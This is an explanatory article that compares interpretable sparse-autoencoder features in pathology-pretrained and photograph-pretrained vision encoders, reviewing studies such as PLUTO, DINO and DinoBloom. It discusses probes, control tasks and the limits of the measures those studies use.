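# Whether domain-specific pretraining gives vision models interpretable concepts that natural-image models lack

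## What is compared: pretrained image models and the concepts inside them

A pretrained image model is a neural network that one group trains on a large collection of images and other groups reuse for their own tasks. The best-known models are trained on photographs. In medicine and biology, a growing number are trained on one kind of specialised image, such as slides of stained tissue, CT scans or micrographs, because researchers expect them to be more useful to specialists than models trained on photographs. One version of this expectation is that specialised training produces internal features that each respond to a single thing an expert could name, such as a type of cell, while training on photographs does not. A 2024 pathology study reported such a difference, but later comparisons disagree about how far it holds.

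### Encoders, embeddings and training without labels

The models in these comparisons are encoders. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. The encoder stays frozen, meaning it gets no further training, and the analysis uses the embeddings it produces.

Most recent encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small squares, turn each square into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between them. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a small one in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares, adds one extra vector to collect information about the whole image, and returns 384 numbers for each of the 197 vectors. Either the extra vector or the vector of a single square can serve as an embedding.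 A tissue slide is far too large for an encoder, so pathologists first cut it into tiles and feed in each tile as a complete image. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, used tiles about 120 micrometres wide, roughly ten cells across.

Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. In DINO, which Caron and colleagues introduced, two copies of one network, a "student" and a "teacher", process different random crops of the same picture. The teacher receives only two large crops, while the student receives those and several small ones. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its output on one crop matches the teacher's output on another, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks could match by returning the same output for every picture, so Caron and colleagues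 recentred and sharpened the teacher's outputs to prevent this. Because the crops differ in position, size and colouring, the outputs can then match only if they depend on what the crops have in common. Caron and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs of objects, without using its labels.

Two larger successors to DINO followed. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second exercise, in which the student sees the picture with some squares hidden and has to match the teacher's output for those squares. It was trained on 142 million web images, picked for their similarity to existing curated collections, and its largest model has 1.1 billion parameters. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled up to 1,689 million images from public Instagram posts, 6.7 billion parameters and an embedding of 4,096 numbers. It also added a loss term,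 Gram anchoring, that keeps the vectors of individual squares from degrading over a long training run. Comparisons often also include CLIP, an encoder trained to match photographs with their captions.

Pathology encoders learn from tissue images instead of photographs, using millions of tiles stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pink and purple dyes. Vilars and colleagues tested eight of them: UNI, UNI2, Virchow, Virchow2, H-Optimus-1, Phikon-v2, Prov-GigaPath and CHIEF. The training method can be almost the same as for natural images. *HERO* (2026), a tissue encoder, combines the crop matching of DINO, the hidden squares of DINOv2 and the Gram anchoring of DINOv3. A pathology encoder and a natural-image encoder could therefore share an algorithm and differ only in their training images, but actual pairs tend to differ in size too. The version of CLIP that Vilars and colleagues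 tested returns 768 numbers per tile, while Virchow returns 2,560.

### Looking for concepts one unit at a time

The direct way to find out whether an encoder has something like a plasma-cell detector (plasma cells are the immune cells that make antibodies) would be to check whether any one of its numbers rises on plasma cells and stays low elsewhere. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. For each unit in a layer, it marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent, then compared them with the regions labelled as containing each of 1,197 concepts. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two sets of regions covered. A unit scoring above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept, and a layer's total was the number of different concepts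 with a detector.

Bau and colleagues also compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different images. A network trained on Places, a collection of scenes, had detectors for more distinct concepts than one trained on ImageNet. They suggested that this is because a scene contains several objects. Self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors, but this may not hold for DINO, because the training tasks of that period, such as colouring in grey pictures or solving jigsaws, were very different from DINO's.

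In their most relevant experiment, they rotated one layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 weighted mixtures of the same units. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo the mixing exactly, but the number of distinct concepts fell by 80 percent. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), retrained the upper layers on top of the rotated units and reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent without the rotation. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how neatly a network's units line up with concepts. The follow-up also took a network trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, after which 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. When training went from Places to ImageNet, 135 did. This is weak evidence that concepts survive a change of images, because continued training starts from the old weights.

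Individual numbers are an even poorer guide in current transformers, because most are polysemantic, meaning that one number rises for several unrelated things. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 axes, one for each number, but it can hold far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. If any one image contains only a few concepts, a network can assign each concept its own direction, and the slight overlaps do little harm. Each number then depends slightly on many concepts. The paper also reports that such directions in DINOv2 are spread over many numbers rather than aligned with single ones.

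### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to recover those directions. It is trained on the embeddings from an already trained encoder, and it rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary.

It first encodes. For an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers it computes $n$ scores, one for each direction in the dictionary:

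$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned table of weights, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. A sparsity rule then turns the scores $h$ into activations $z$, most of which are zero. Finally the network decodes, adding up the dictionary directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$) in the amounts that $z$ gives:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

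Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. An SAE feature is one direction together with its activation on each image.

Three sparsity rules are in common use. The first, used by Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, sets negative scores to zero and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features. TopK has no penalty and keeps the $k$ largest scores of each embedding. BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ embeddings, so a crowded tile can use more features than an empty one. Vilars and colleagues use BatchTopK with $k = 64$ and batches of 2,048 tiles, which leaves 131,072 active scores per batch.

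A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The embedding has two numbers, the dictionary has four directions, and all offsets are zero. The encoder scores each direction by its inner product with the embedding. Direction A corresponds to plasma cells and direction B to fat. One tile has the embedding (1.8, 1.1).

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation under TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
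| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.10 | 0 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.20 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.10 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.68, 1.26), and the squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. So the SAE represents the tile as "plasma cells, 2.10" and omits the small amount of fat.

Under the L1 rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, keeping both A and B would reproduce the embedding exactly, with a loss of 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15. Dropping B lowers the loss to 0.04 + 0.5 × 2.10 = 1.09, so training pushes B to zero. It also shrinks A somewhat below 2.10, a distortion that TopK avoids. BatchTopK differs from TopK when there is a second, nearly blank tile with the embedding (0.08, 0.06), whose only positive score is 0.10, for A. TopK keeps that 0.10. BatchTopK, which keeps an average of one feature per tile, keeps 2.10 and 0.20 from the first tile and no features from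 the nearly blank one.

Reading the raw axes individually is misleading. With the same numbers, a value of 1.2 in the first position could come from A at strength 1.5 or from B at strength 2.0, so that position alone can't distinguish plasma cells from fat.

The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor, 2 in the toy case. Vilars and colleagues use 8, which gives 6,144 features for CLIP and 20,480 for Virchow. Fel and colleagues rewrote the 768 numbers of a mid-sized DINOv2 as 32,000 directions, about 42 times as many, with 8 active for each square of the image. Large dictionaries develop dead features. A feature whose score is never high enough to be selected contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no error signal with which to correct it, and it stays inactive. To fix this, Vilars and colleagues add a loss term that trains features with no activation in 10 million samples to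 reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed.

This procedure finds features without reference to named concepts such as plasma cells. An SAE feature is a direction and a list of activations, whereas a concept is a property of the image that people can name and check. Someone has to match the two afterwards, typically by looking at the images that activate the feature most. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and nothing else. SAEs are not guaranteed to find such features, because they rely on the assumption that each embedding is a sum of a few directions. Fel and colleagues doubt that this assumption fully describes DINOv2. The directions they found are closer together than near-perpendicular packing would predict, and a handful of features, which encode position in the image, are active almost everywhere. The encoder may therefore represent a concept even when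 the dictionary has no feature for it.

### A probe and a single feature

A linear probe is a linear model trained on labeled images to predict one concept from the whole embedding. If it does well on held-out images, the embedding contains information about the concept that can be recovered with a weighted sum of the embedding's values.

Researchers routinely test encoders by probing. Caron and colleagues, for example, reported 80.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet for a linear classifier on frozen DINO features. Probing is a much more permissive test than looking for a single SAE feature, because a probe can put weight on every number in the embedding and is trained with labels for the concept. An SAE feature is one direction, learned without labels. Vilars and colleagues point out that a regression can recover the marker genes of a cell type from a mixture of many directions, even when no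 single unit tracks that cell. A claim that a photograph-trained model "lacks" the concept of plasma cells could therefore mean that the information is absent, or only that no single feature isolates it.

A probe is usually better than an SAE for detecting a concept that someone has already specified. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE activations did not beat classifiers built on the language model's own vectors. They attribute this to the reconstruction carrying less information than the original, as when the toy example dropped its 0.20 of fat. They consider SAEs useful when nobody knows beforehand which concepts to look for.

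### What hangs on the answer

Stevens and colleagues compared two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, by their features. In CLIP they found a feature that fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest match they found in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but across ImageNet it fired most strongly on lamps. They attribute the difference to CLIP's captions. That may well be right, but the two encoders also learned from different pictures, and searching one dictionary per encoder cannot separate the two explanations. The question about domain pretraining is similarly whether an encoder trained on tissue images has features for concepts that have no feature in an encoder trained on photographs, and whether the training images are the reason.

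The question matters partly because domain pretraining costs money. *HERO* took about ten days on 32 A100 processors (some 7,700 processor-hours), and a laboratory that wants its own domain model must also collect the slides. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv2 took about 22,000 hours on the same type of processor, but Meta has already paid for that training and anyone can download the model. Whether specialised training is worth its cost seems to depend on the task. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 a second time, on 493 million satellite images with nearly the same settings. The satellite version estimated the height of forest canopy more accurately (a mean error of 2.02 against 2.17 on one French dataset), while the web version was better at finding objects in aerial pictures (80.5 against 76.6 on a standard detection score). If domain pretraining also produced features that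 experts could read and check, that would be a reason to pay for it even where accuracy is equal.

The other part is scientific. A good score on tumour subtyping does not show what the model relied on. Vilars and colleagues note that it could be the tumour cells, the connective tissue or the invading immune cells. Features could give a more specific answer, and Peng and colleagues hope to use them in the health sciences to find predictors of disease that nobody had thought to test. Before treating such a feature as a discovery about tissue, a pathologist has to know whether it reflects a regularity of tissue that the encoder learned in training or is a by-product of how the dictionary was built.

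## The pathology study that made the claim

The claim comes from *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* by Le and colleagues (2024) at PathAI, a company that builds software for analysing tissue slides. They trained an SAE on embeddings from PLUTO, PathAI's tissue encoder, and found features whose activation rises and falls with a tile's count of plasma cells or of lymphocytes (the family of small immune cells from which plasma cells develop). When they repeated the procedure on a DINO encoder trained on photographs, they found no such features.

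Le and colleagues added the comparison with photographs late. Their first preprint, from July 2024, was a preliminary look at tissue images, both alone and paired with gene expression measurements. They then presented a version at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, and the abstract of that paper doesn't mention natural images. They added the DINO comparison when they revised the preprint in December 2024. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), a second workshop paper, repeats the comparison and describes the features as "unique to the pathology-pretrained model". "Unique" is too strong, since they compared PLUTO with only one other encoder.

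### PLUTO and the DINO baseline

Both encoders are ViT-S, the small vision transformer that Caron and colleagues used for DINO, and both produce embeddings of 384 numbers. Le and colleagues represent each tile by its CLS embedding, an extra vector for the whole image. Matching the encoders in size strengthens the design, because a larger embedding could have more interpretable features for reasons unrelated to tissue.

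The two encoders' training differs in several ways besides the subject of the images. *PLUTO* (Juyal, Padigela and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tissue encoder was trained.

| | PLUTO | DINO baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 195 million tiles from 158,852 slides | about 1.2 million photographs (ImageNet-1k) |
| Magnification | four levels, from 5× to 40× | does not apply |
| Training tasks | matching crops, matching hidden squares, redrawing hidden pixels | matching crops |
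| Side of the squares | 8, 16 or 32 pixels, varying during training | one fixed size |

Juyal and colleagues started from the method of DINOv2 and added two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DINO}} + L_{\text{iBOT}} + L_{\text{MAE}} + L_{\text{Fourier}}$$

The first two terms are DINOv2's crop matching and hidden-square matching. The third, taken from the masked autoencoder, measures the pixel error when the network redraws a hidden part of the tile. The fourth splits the redrawn tile and the original into coarse structure and fine detail and measures the error in each, with five times as much weight on the coarse part. Juyal and colleagues added pixel reconstruction because a photograph usually centres on an object, whereas a slide holds thousands of nuclei, cells and glands of different sizes.

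These extra terms could affect the result. Suppose a tile has three plasma cells in one corner. One large crop may contain them while the other doesn't, so crop matching alone does little to train the network to record them. Redrawing hidden pixels does more, because the network has to predict what a missing nucleus looks like. Some of PLUTO's sensitivity to single cell types may therefore come from the training task, and a DINO network trained on tissue with crop matching alone might have less of it.

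The choice of tiles also matters. Juyal and colleagues supplemented their slides with samples from more than four million regions that pathologists had marked by hand, including lymphocytes, blood vessels and particular growth patterns of prostate cancer. They discarded the labels before training, but these regions still appeared more often in PLUTO's training data than they would have in a random sample of tissue. This can reasonably be counted as part of domain pretraining, but it means that experts influenced which cells appeared most often in the training data, and Le and colleagues then tested PLUTO on some of the same kinds of cell.

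### From slides to correlations

Le and colleagues ran about 1.1 million tiles through the encoder and trained an SAE with 3,072 features on the resulting embeddings, an expansion factor of 8. To find out what the features respond to, they used PathExplore, another PathAI model, to count five types of cells in each tile: plasma cells, lymphocytes, macrophages (immune cells that engulf debris and microbes), cancer cells, and fibroblasts (the cells that make connective tissue).

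They then correlated each feature's activation with the count of each cell type across tiles. With 3,072 features and five cell types, this gave 15,360 correlations, and the result of interest is the highest correlation for each cell type.

The SAE learns without the counts, which are used only to choose the best of its 3,072 features. Choosing the best raises the winning correlation somewhat, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a chance match. This increase gives PLUTO no advantage over DINO as long as both dictionaries are the same size and have a similar share of features in use.

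PLUTO's best correlations vary widely between cell types. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in the count that a linear prediction from the feature accounts for.

| Cell type | Best correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

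DINO's correlations are weak. Le and colleagues show them in a figure, so readers have to estimate the gap between DINO and PLUTO by eye. The gap can't be large for fibroblasts, because PLUTO's best feature for them reaches a correlation of only 0.21. The claim that tissue training produces features for single cell types therefore rests mostly on plasma cells and lymphocytes, the two examples in the 2025 abstract.

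A correlation of 0.70 is hard to judge, because a feature can detect a cell type perfectly and still correlate imperfectly with its count. In an invented set of ten tiles, seven have no plasma cells and the other three have 2, 4 and 12. A feature that is equally active on those three tiles and inactive on the other seven detects plasma cells perfectly, but its correlation with the count is only 0.76 because it doesn't distinguish 2 cells from 12. Compared with that, 0.70 looks quite good. But a feature can also reach a high correlation without responding to plasma cells at all, if it responds to something that tends to accompany them, such as inflamed tissue.

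The low figure for cancer cells is surprising, since they are often the most conspicuous thing on a tumour slide. It may be low because cancer cells from different organs look different. If the dictionary has one feature for a lung tumour and another for a prostate tumour, each will correlate only weakly with a count that pools every kind of cancer cell, even if each feature is specific and easy to name. Plasma cells look much the same in any organ, which would help to explain why they have the highest correlation.

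### The entropy measure and its blind spots

A feature for inflammation in general would track both plasma cells and lymphocytes, so a high correlation with one cell type doesn't make a feature monosemantic. Le and colleagues therefore also use entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread, to describe how a feature's correlations are distributed over the five cell types. Divide each correlation $r_i$ by the sum of all five to get a share $p_i$, and then compute

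$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if a feature correlates with only one cell type, and $\log_{10} 5$, or about 0.70, if it correlates equally with all five.

An invented feature might have a correlation of 0.70 with plasma cells, 0.08 with lymphocytes, 0.08 with macrophages, 0.05 with cancer cells and 0.05 with fibroblasts. Dividing each correlation by their sum, 0.96, gives shares of about 0.729, 0.083, 0.083, 0.052 and 0.052. Plasma cells contribute 0.100 to the entropy, lymphocytes and macrophages 0.090 each, and cancer cells and fibroblasts 0.067 each. The total is about 0.41, well below the maximum, as it should be for a feature that mostly follows one cell type.

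Two more invented features show what the number leaves out.

| Feature | Plasma | Lymphocyte | Macrophage | Cancer | Fibroblast | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Each of feature B's correlations is a tenth of A's. Dividing by the sum removes that difference, so the two have the same entropy, although B accounts for only half a percent of the variation in plasma cells and would be useless for finding them. By entropy alone, B is also more monosemantic than C, even though C correlates with plasma cells as strongly as A does. Low entropy is therefore informative only for a feature that also has a high correlation. This matters for any comparison with DINO, where the correlations are weak, because an encoder could have a low average entropy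 even if none of its features tracked any cell type well.

The measure also covers only the five cell types that PathExplore counted. A feature active on plasma cells and on anything outside the five, such as pen marks, mucus or red blood cells, has the same low entropy as one active only on plasma cells, provided the additional material does not coincide with one of the other four types. Low entropy over five cell types is therefore weak evidence that a feature is monosemantic.

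The measure also errs in the other direction, by penalising a feature for the way tissue is arranged. Plasma cells and lymphocytes, for example, often gather in the same inflamed areas of a slide. Suppose that their counts correlate at 0.4, and that a feature equals the plasma-cell count plus unrelated noise and correlates with that count at 0.70. Its correlation with the lymphocyte count will then be 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28, even though it contains no information about lymphocytes beyond what the plasma-cell count provides. Replacing 0.08 with 0.28 in feature A raises the entropy from 0.41 to 0.48.

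### Layers, scanners, new slides and a second dictionary

Le and colleagues also followed the features through PLUTO's 12 layers and found that the plasma-cell feature emerged at layer 10. This is some evidence that the feature depends on more than colour. Plasma cells have purple-tinted bodies in the standard stain, but a feature that only measured the amount of purple in a tile would not need ten layers of processing. One would expect a late appearance if the network first has to combine the shape of the nucleus, its texture and its surroundings.

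The late appearance may also arise because the CLS vector, which summarizes the whole tile, starts out the same for every image and picks up information from the squares layer by layer. The vectors of single squares could distinguish plasma cells some layers before the CLS vector does. Depth also matters for the baseline, because DINO's last layers produce outputs suited to matching crops of photographs. Any information DINO encodes about tissue might therefore be easier to find in a middle layer.

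A second concern was that a feature might respond to the scanner rather than the tissue. Scanners produce slightly different colours and sharpness from the same slide, and hospitals differ in both their scanners and their patients, so such a feature could still correlate with disease. Le and colleagues found that PLUTO's deeper layers are more robust to scanner type than its earlier ones. This seems plausible given its training data, which came from 11 kinds of scanner and more than 50 sites. The finding makes a scanner artefact a less likely explanation of the late-layer plasma-cell feature.

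To check that the features weren't peculiar to the original slides, Le and colleagues examined slides from CPTAC, an American consortium that studies tumour proteins, and found biologically relevant features there too. They also compared two SAEs, which agreed at 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SAE training starts from random weights, and a feature that appears in only one dictionary may be an accident of that run, so close agreement is reassuring.

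Both checks test whether PLUTO's features are stable, and the evidence that they are is fairly good. The checks provide much less evidence about how PLUTO compares with DINO. Even if a plasma-cell feature appeared in every SAE trained on PLUTO and on slides from any hospital, it could be missing from DINO's dictionary because of the training images, the pixel reconstruction, the selected tiles, or the difficulty of isolating a direction that DINO does have.

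### The 2025 version and the remaining doubts

*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, the 2025 workshop paper, keeps the main findings, including the comparison with natural images, and adds a discussion of the limitations of SAEs. The group acknowledges that more work is needed before the features are completely monosemantic. The new title is also more cautious, referring to evaluating how useful SAEs are rather than learning relevant features. The correlations already suggested this limitation. Even the best plasma-cell feature leaves half the variation in the count unexplained, and for three of the five cell types no single feature explains more than about 14 percent.

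The concession concerns how clean PLUTO's features are, but the comparison with DINO also has weaknesses. Le and colleagues did not train a linear probe on DINO, so its embeddings may encode the plasma-cell count without any single feature isolating it. They compared only two encoders, whereas Vilars and colleagues later tested eleven. Le and colleagues also took their cell counts from a model, which can miscount. They had no null baseline, such as an untrained encoder, to show how strongly the best of 3,072 features would correlate with the count when there is no concept to find.

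## First test: whether the information is missing or only spread out

Le and colleagues found no plasma-cell feature in the dictionary they trained on DINO. One possible reason is that DINO's embeddings contain no information about plasma cells. Another is that the information is spread over several features, each of which also responds to other things. DINO may also have a direction for plasma cells alone that the SAE failed to learn. Someone could say that the model "lacks" the concept in all three cases, but training on photographs left the information out only in the first. A linear probe on the same embeddings would show whether the information is there.

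### What a probe and a feature would show

| State of the encoder | Linear probe | Best SAE feature | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent: the embedding doesn't carry the information | near chance | near chance | The encoder lacks the concept, at least in a form that a weighted sum can read |
| Spread out: several features carry it together | good | weak | The information is present, but no feature isolates it |
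| Missed: one direction carries it, but the SAE didn't learn it | good | weak | The dictionary is at fault, and another SAE might find the feature |

"Spread out" and "missed" give the same pair of results. They are also harder to distinguish in principle than they seem, because a successful probe's weights form a direction in the embedding space in both cases. In the spread-out case, that direction is a mixture of features for simpler properties.

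Suppose an encoder has one feature for an off-centre nucleus, one for clumped chromatin and one for a purple cell body. In an invented test set, plasma cells have all three properties and every other cell has exactly two, with each pair equally common. Each feature is active on all the plasma cells and two thirds of the others. AUC is the probability that a random plasma cell scores higher than a random other cell, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. Each feature alone has an AUC of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67. A probe that adds the three features gives every plasma cell a 3 and every other cell a 2, so its AUC is 1.

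An SAE can miss a concept that is rare, or that changes the embedding only slightly, because the concept contributes little to the average reconstruction error in the training objective. Training more SAEs, with different sizes and random starting weights, helps to check for this. If any of them has a good plasma-cell feature, the first dictionary missed it. If none does, the information is probably spread out, though a better SAE could still find one. The probe can also be run on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as well as on $x$. If it succeeds on $x$ and fails on $\hat{x}$, the SAE has discarded the information, so its dictionary can't show whether the encoder has the concept.

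The probe and the feature need the same kind of score. *SPARC* (2025), a study of SAEs trained across several models, fits a logistic model to each of 432 labelled concepts, using a single feature's activation as the only input. To compare a feature with the probe, a pathologist would pick the best feature on the training slides and then score both on held-out slides. *SPARC* also notes that this kind of scoring assumes each labelled concept has an isolated direction, which is in doubt for DINO.

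### Running the probe

For plasma cells the probe can be a logistic regression, which converts its weighted sum into a probability. With embeddings $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ for $N$ tiles, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i,\; w\cdot x_i+b\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and the last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights.

The penalty matters because embeddings are long. A linear classifier on $d$ numbers can fit any labelling of $d+1$ examples, as long as the examples don't all lie on one hyperplane. With Virchow's 2,560 numbers per tile, a probe without a penalty could fit 2,561 randomly labelled tiles perfectly. The strength of the penalty has to be chosen using data that are not part of the final score. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tries ten strengths and keeps the one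 that does best on validation data. When comparing two encoders, it seems sensible to choose the strength separately for each, since their embeddings can differ in length and scale.

Held-out tiles should come from held-out slides, and preferably from held-out patients. Tiles from one slide share a patient, a stain batch and a scanner. If a slide has tiles in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by associating features specific to that slide with its inflammation label.

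The choice of vector to probe also matters. Le and colleagues used one embedding for a whole tile, which may dilute the signal from a single small cell. CellPath-Bench, a benchmark that Vilars and colleagues cite, instead runs linear probes on embeddings sampled at individual nuclei, in 25 tissue sections with gene-expression measurements. The test should also probe several layers, since the last may not be the best for tissue.

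### Control tasks: does the probe read the concept or learn it?

A probe is trained with labels, so a high score might come from what the probe has learned rather than from what the encoder represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 tags, using the vector that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

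| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they can also memorise a lot. Shrinking the hidden layer or adding a suitable weight penalty made the nonlinear probe more selective, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not reliably do so.

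Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers is closer to a comparison of two encoders. A probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses this. Similarly, an encoder could score a point or two higher on plasma cells because its embeddings make slides easy to recognise.

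For tissue, the random labels can be assigned to slides instead of words. Giving each slide one random label and testing on other tiles from the same slides measures how easily a probe can memorise slides. This control can only score at chance on held-out slides, because their labels are random and new. Shuffling labels within groups, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for language models, gives a control that still works on held-out slides. For tissue, this would mean shuffling the plasma-cell labels among the tiles of each slide, so that each slide's total stays the same. The control probe uses the same data splits and penalty as the real one.

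Suppose that 80 of 100 tiles on one slide contain plasma cells, against 10 of 100 on another. A probe that can tell the two slides apart, but not the tiles within each slide, reaches an AUC of 0.85. It could do almost as well on held-out slides if inflamed slides generally look alike. The shuffled control would also score about 0.85, which would show that the probe's score comes from differences between slides.

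The result of a single shuffle can be high or low by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages the results of ten shuffles. It also reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes, so a probe with a 10 percent error scores 0.75 if the control's error is 40 percent. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) divides by the spread of the control scores, because its two kinds of control differed more in spread than in average.

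*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be trivial and quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the encoder as well as the probe. If PLUTO had higher selectivity than DINO, it might be because PLUTO represents plasma cells better, or because slides are harder to recognise from its embeddings. A comparison of the two should report the real and control scores separately.

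### Photograph-trained encoders on blood cells

There is good evidence that frozen natural-image encoders carry a lot of specialist information. In *DinoBloom*, Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained a family of encoders on more than 380,000 images of white blood cells from 13 datasets. They compared these with DINOv2 and two tissue encoders, CTransPath and Phikon, using a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new cell the label of the training cell with the closest embedding.

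The scores below are weighted F1. A cell type's F1 score combines the share of its cells that the classifier identifies with the share of the classifier's labels for that type that are correct. The weighted average gives common types more weight. The bone-marrow set has 21 cell types. The external set, Acevedo, has 11 types of blood cell, and Koch and colleagues excluded it from DinoBloom's training.

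| Encoder | Bone marrow, nearest neighbour | Bone marrow, probe | External, nearest neighbour | External, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 43.2 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 87.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 41.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 90.1 |
| CTransPath (tissue) | 49.1 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| Phikon (tissue) | 47.5 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 88.2 |
| DinoBloom-S | 78.4 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| DinoBloom-G | 80.0 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 |

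All four DinoBloom models have probe scores between 84.9 and 85.7 on bone marrow, compared with 73.5 for the largest DINOv2. DINOv2 therefore carries less of the information, but it still carries a good deal for these cells as a group. Its balanced accuracy, which counts all 21 types equally, is 52.1 percent, while guessing would give about 5 percent.

The gap between the two largest models is far wider with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with a probe, at 39 points against 11. A probe can put a large weight on a direction that varies only slightly and ignore the rest, but a nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights, so the directions that vary most dominate the distances. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for staining and the second for cell type. A new cell of type A is at (4, 0), and the training cells are one of type A at (0, 0) and one of type B at (3.5, 1). The new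 cell is 4.0 from the A and 1.1 from the B, so the classifier picks B, while a probe that uses only the second number gets it right. Cell type therefore seems to account for a small part of the variation between blood-cell images in DINOv2, and training on blood cells made it a much larger part.

This matters for the missing plasma-cell feature. SAE training minimizes squared error, so it also favours whatever varies most. If plasma cells change DINO's embeddings only slightly, an SAE with a limited number of active features may leave them out even though a probe could find them. This is only an inference, because Koch and colleagues trained no SAEs, but it would explain Le and colleagues' result even if the embeddings contain the information.

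The bone-marrow figures probably exaggerate the benefit of domain pretraining. DinoBloom's training images included the training split of the same bone-marrow dataset, without labels, and that dataset is stained differently from all the others. Koch and colleagues split their leukaemia data by patient but describe no such rule for the bone-marrow cells, so cells from one patient may be in both the training and test sets. On the external set, the probe gap between models of equal size shrinks to between 1.7 and 2.9 points, and the smallest DinoBloom only ties with the largest DINOv2. The nearest-neighbour gap there is still at least 11 points. The probe gap may have shrunk partly because the external set is easier, since every probe scores above 80 on it.

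DinoBloom is also not purely a domain model, because Koch and colleagues started from DINOv2's weights and continued training for 45 minutes to four hours on eight A100 GPUs. The result is therefore more relevant to deciding whether to adapt an existing encoder than to what a model can learn from blood-cell images alone.

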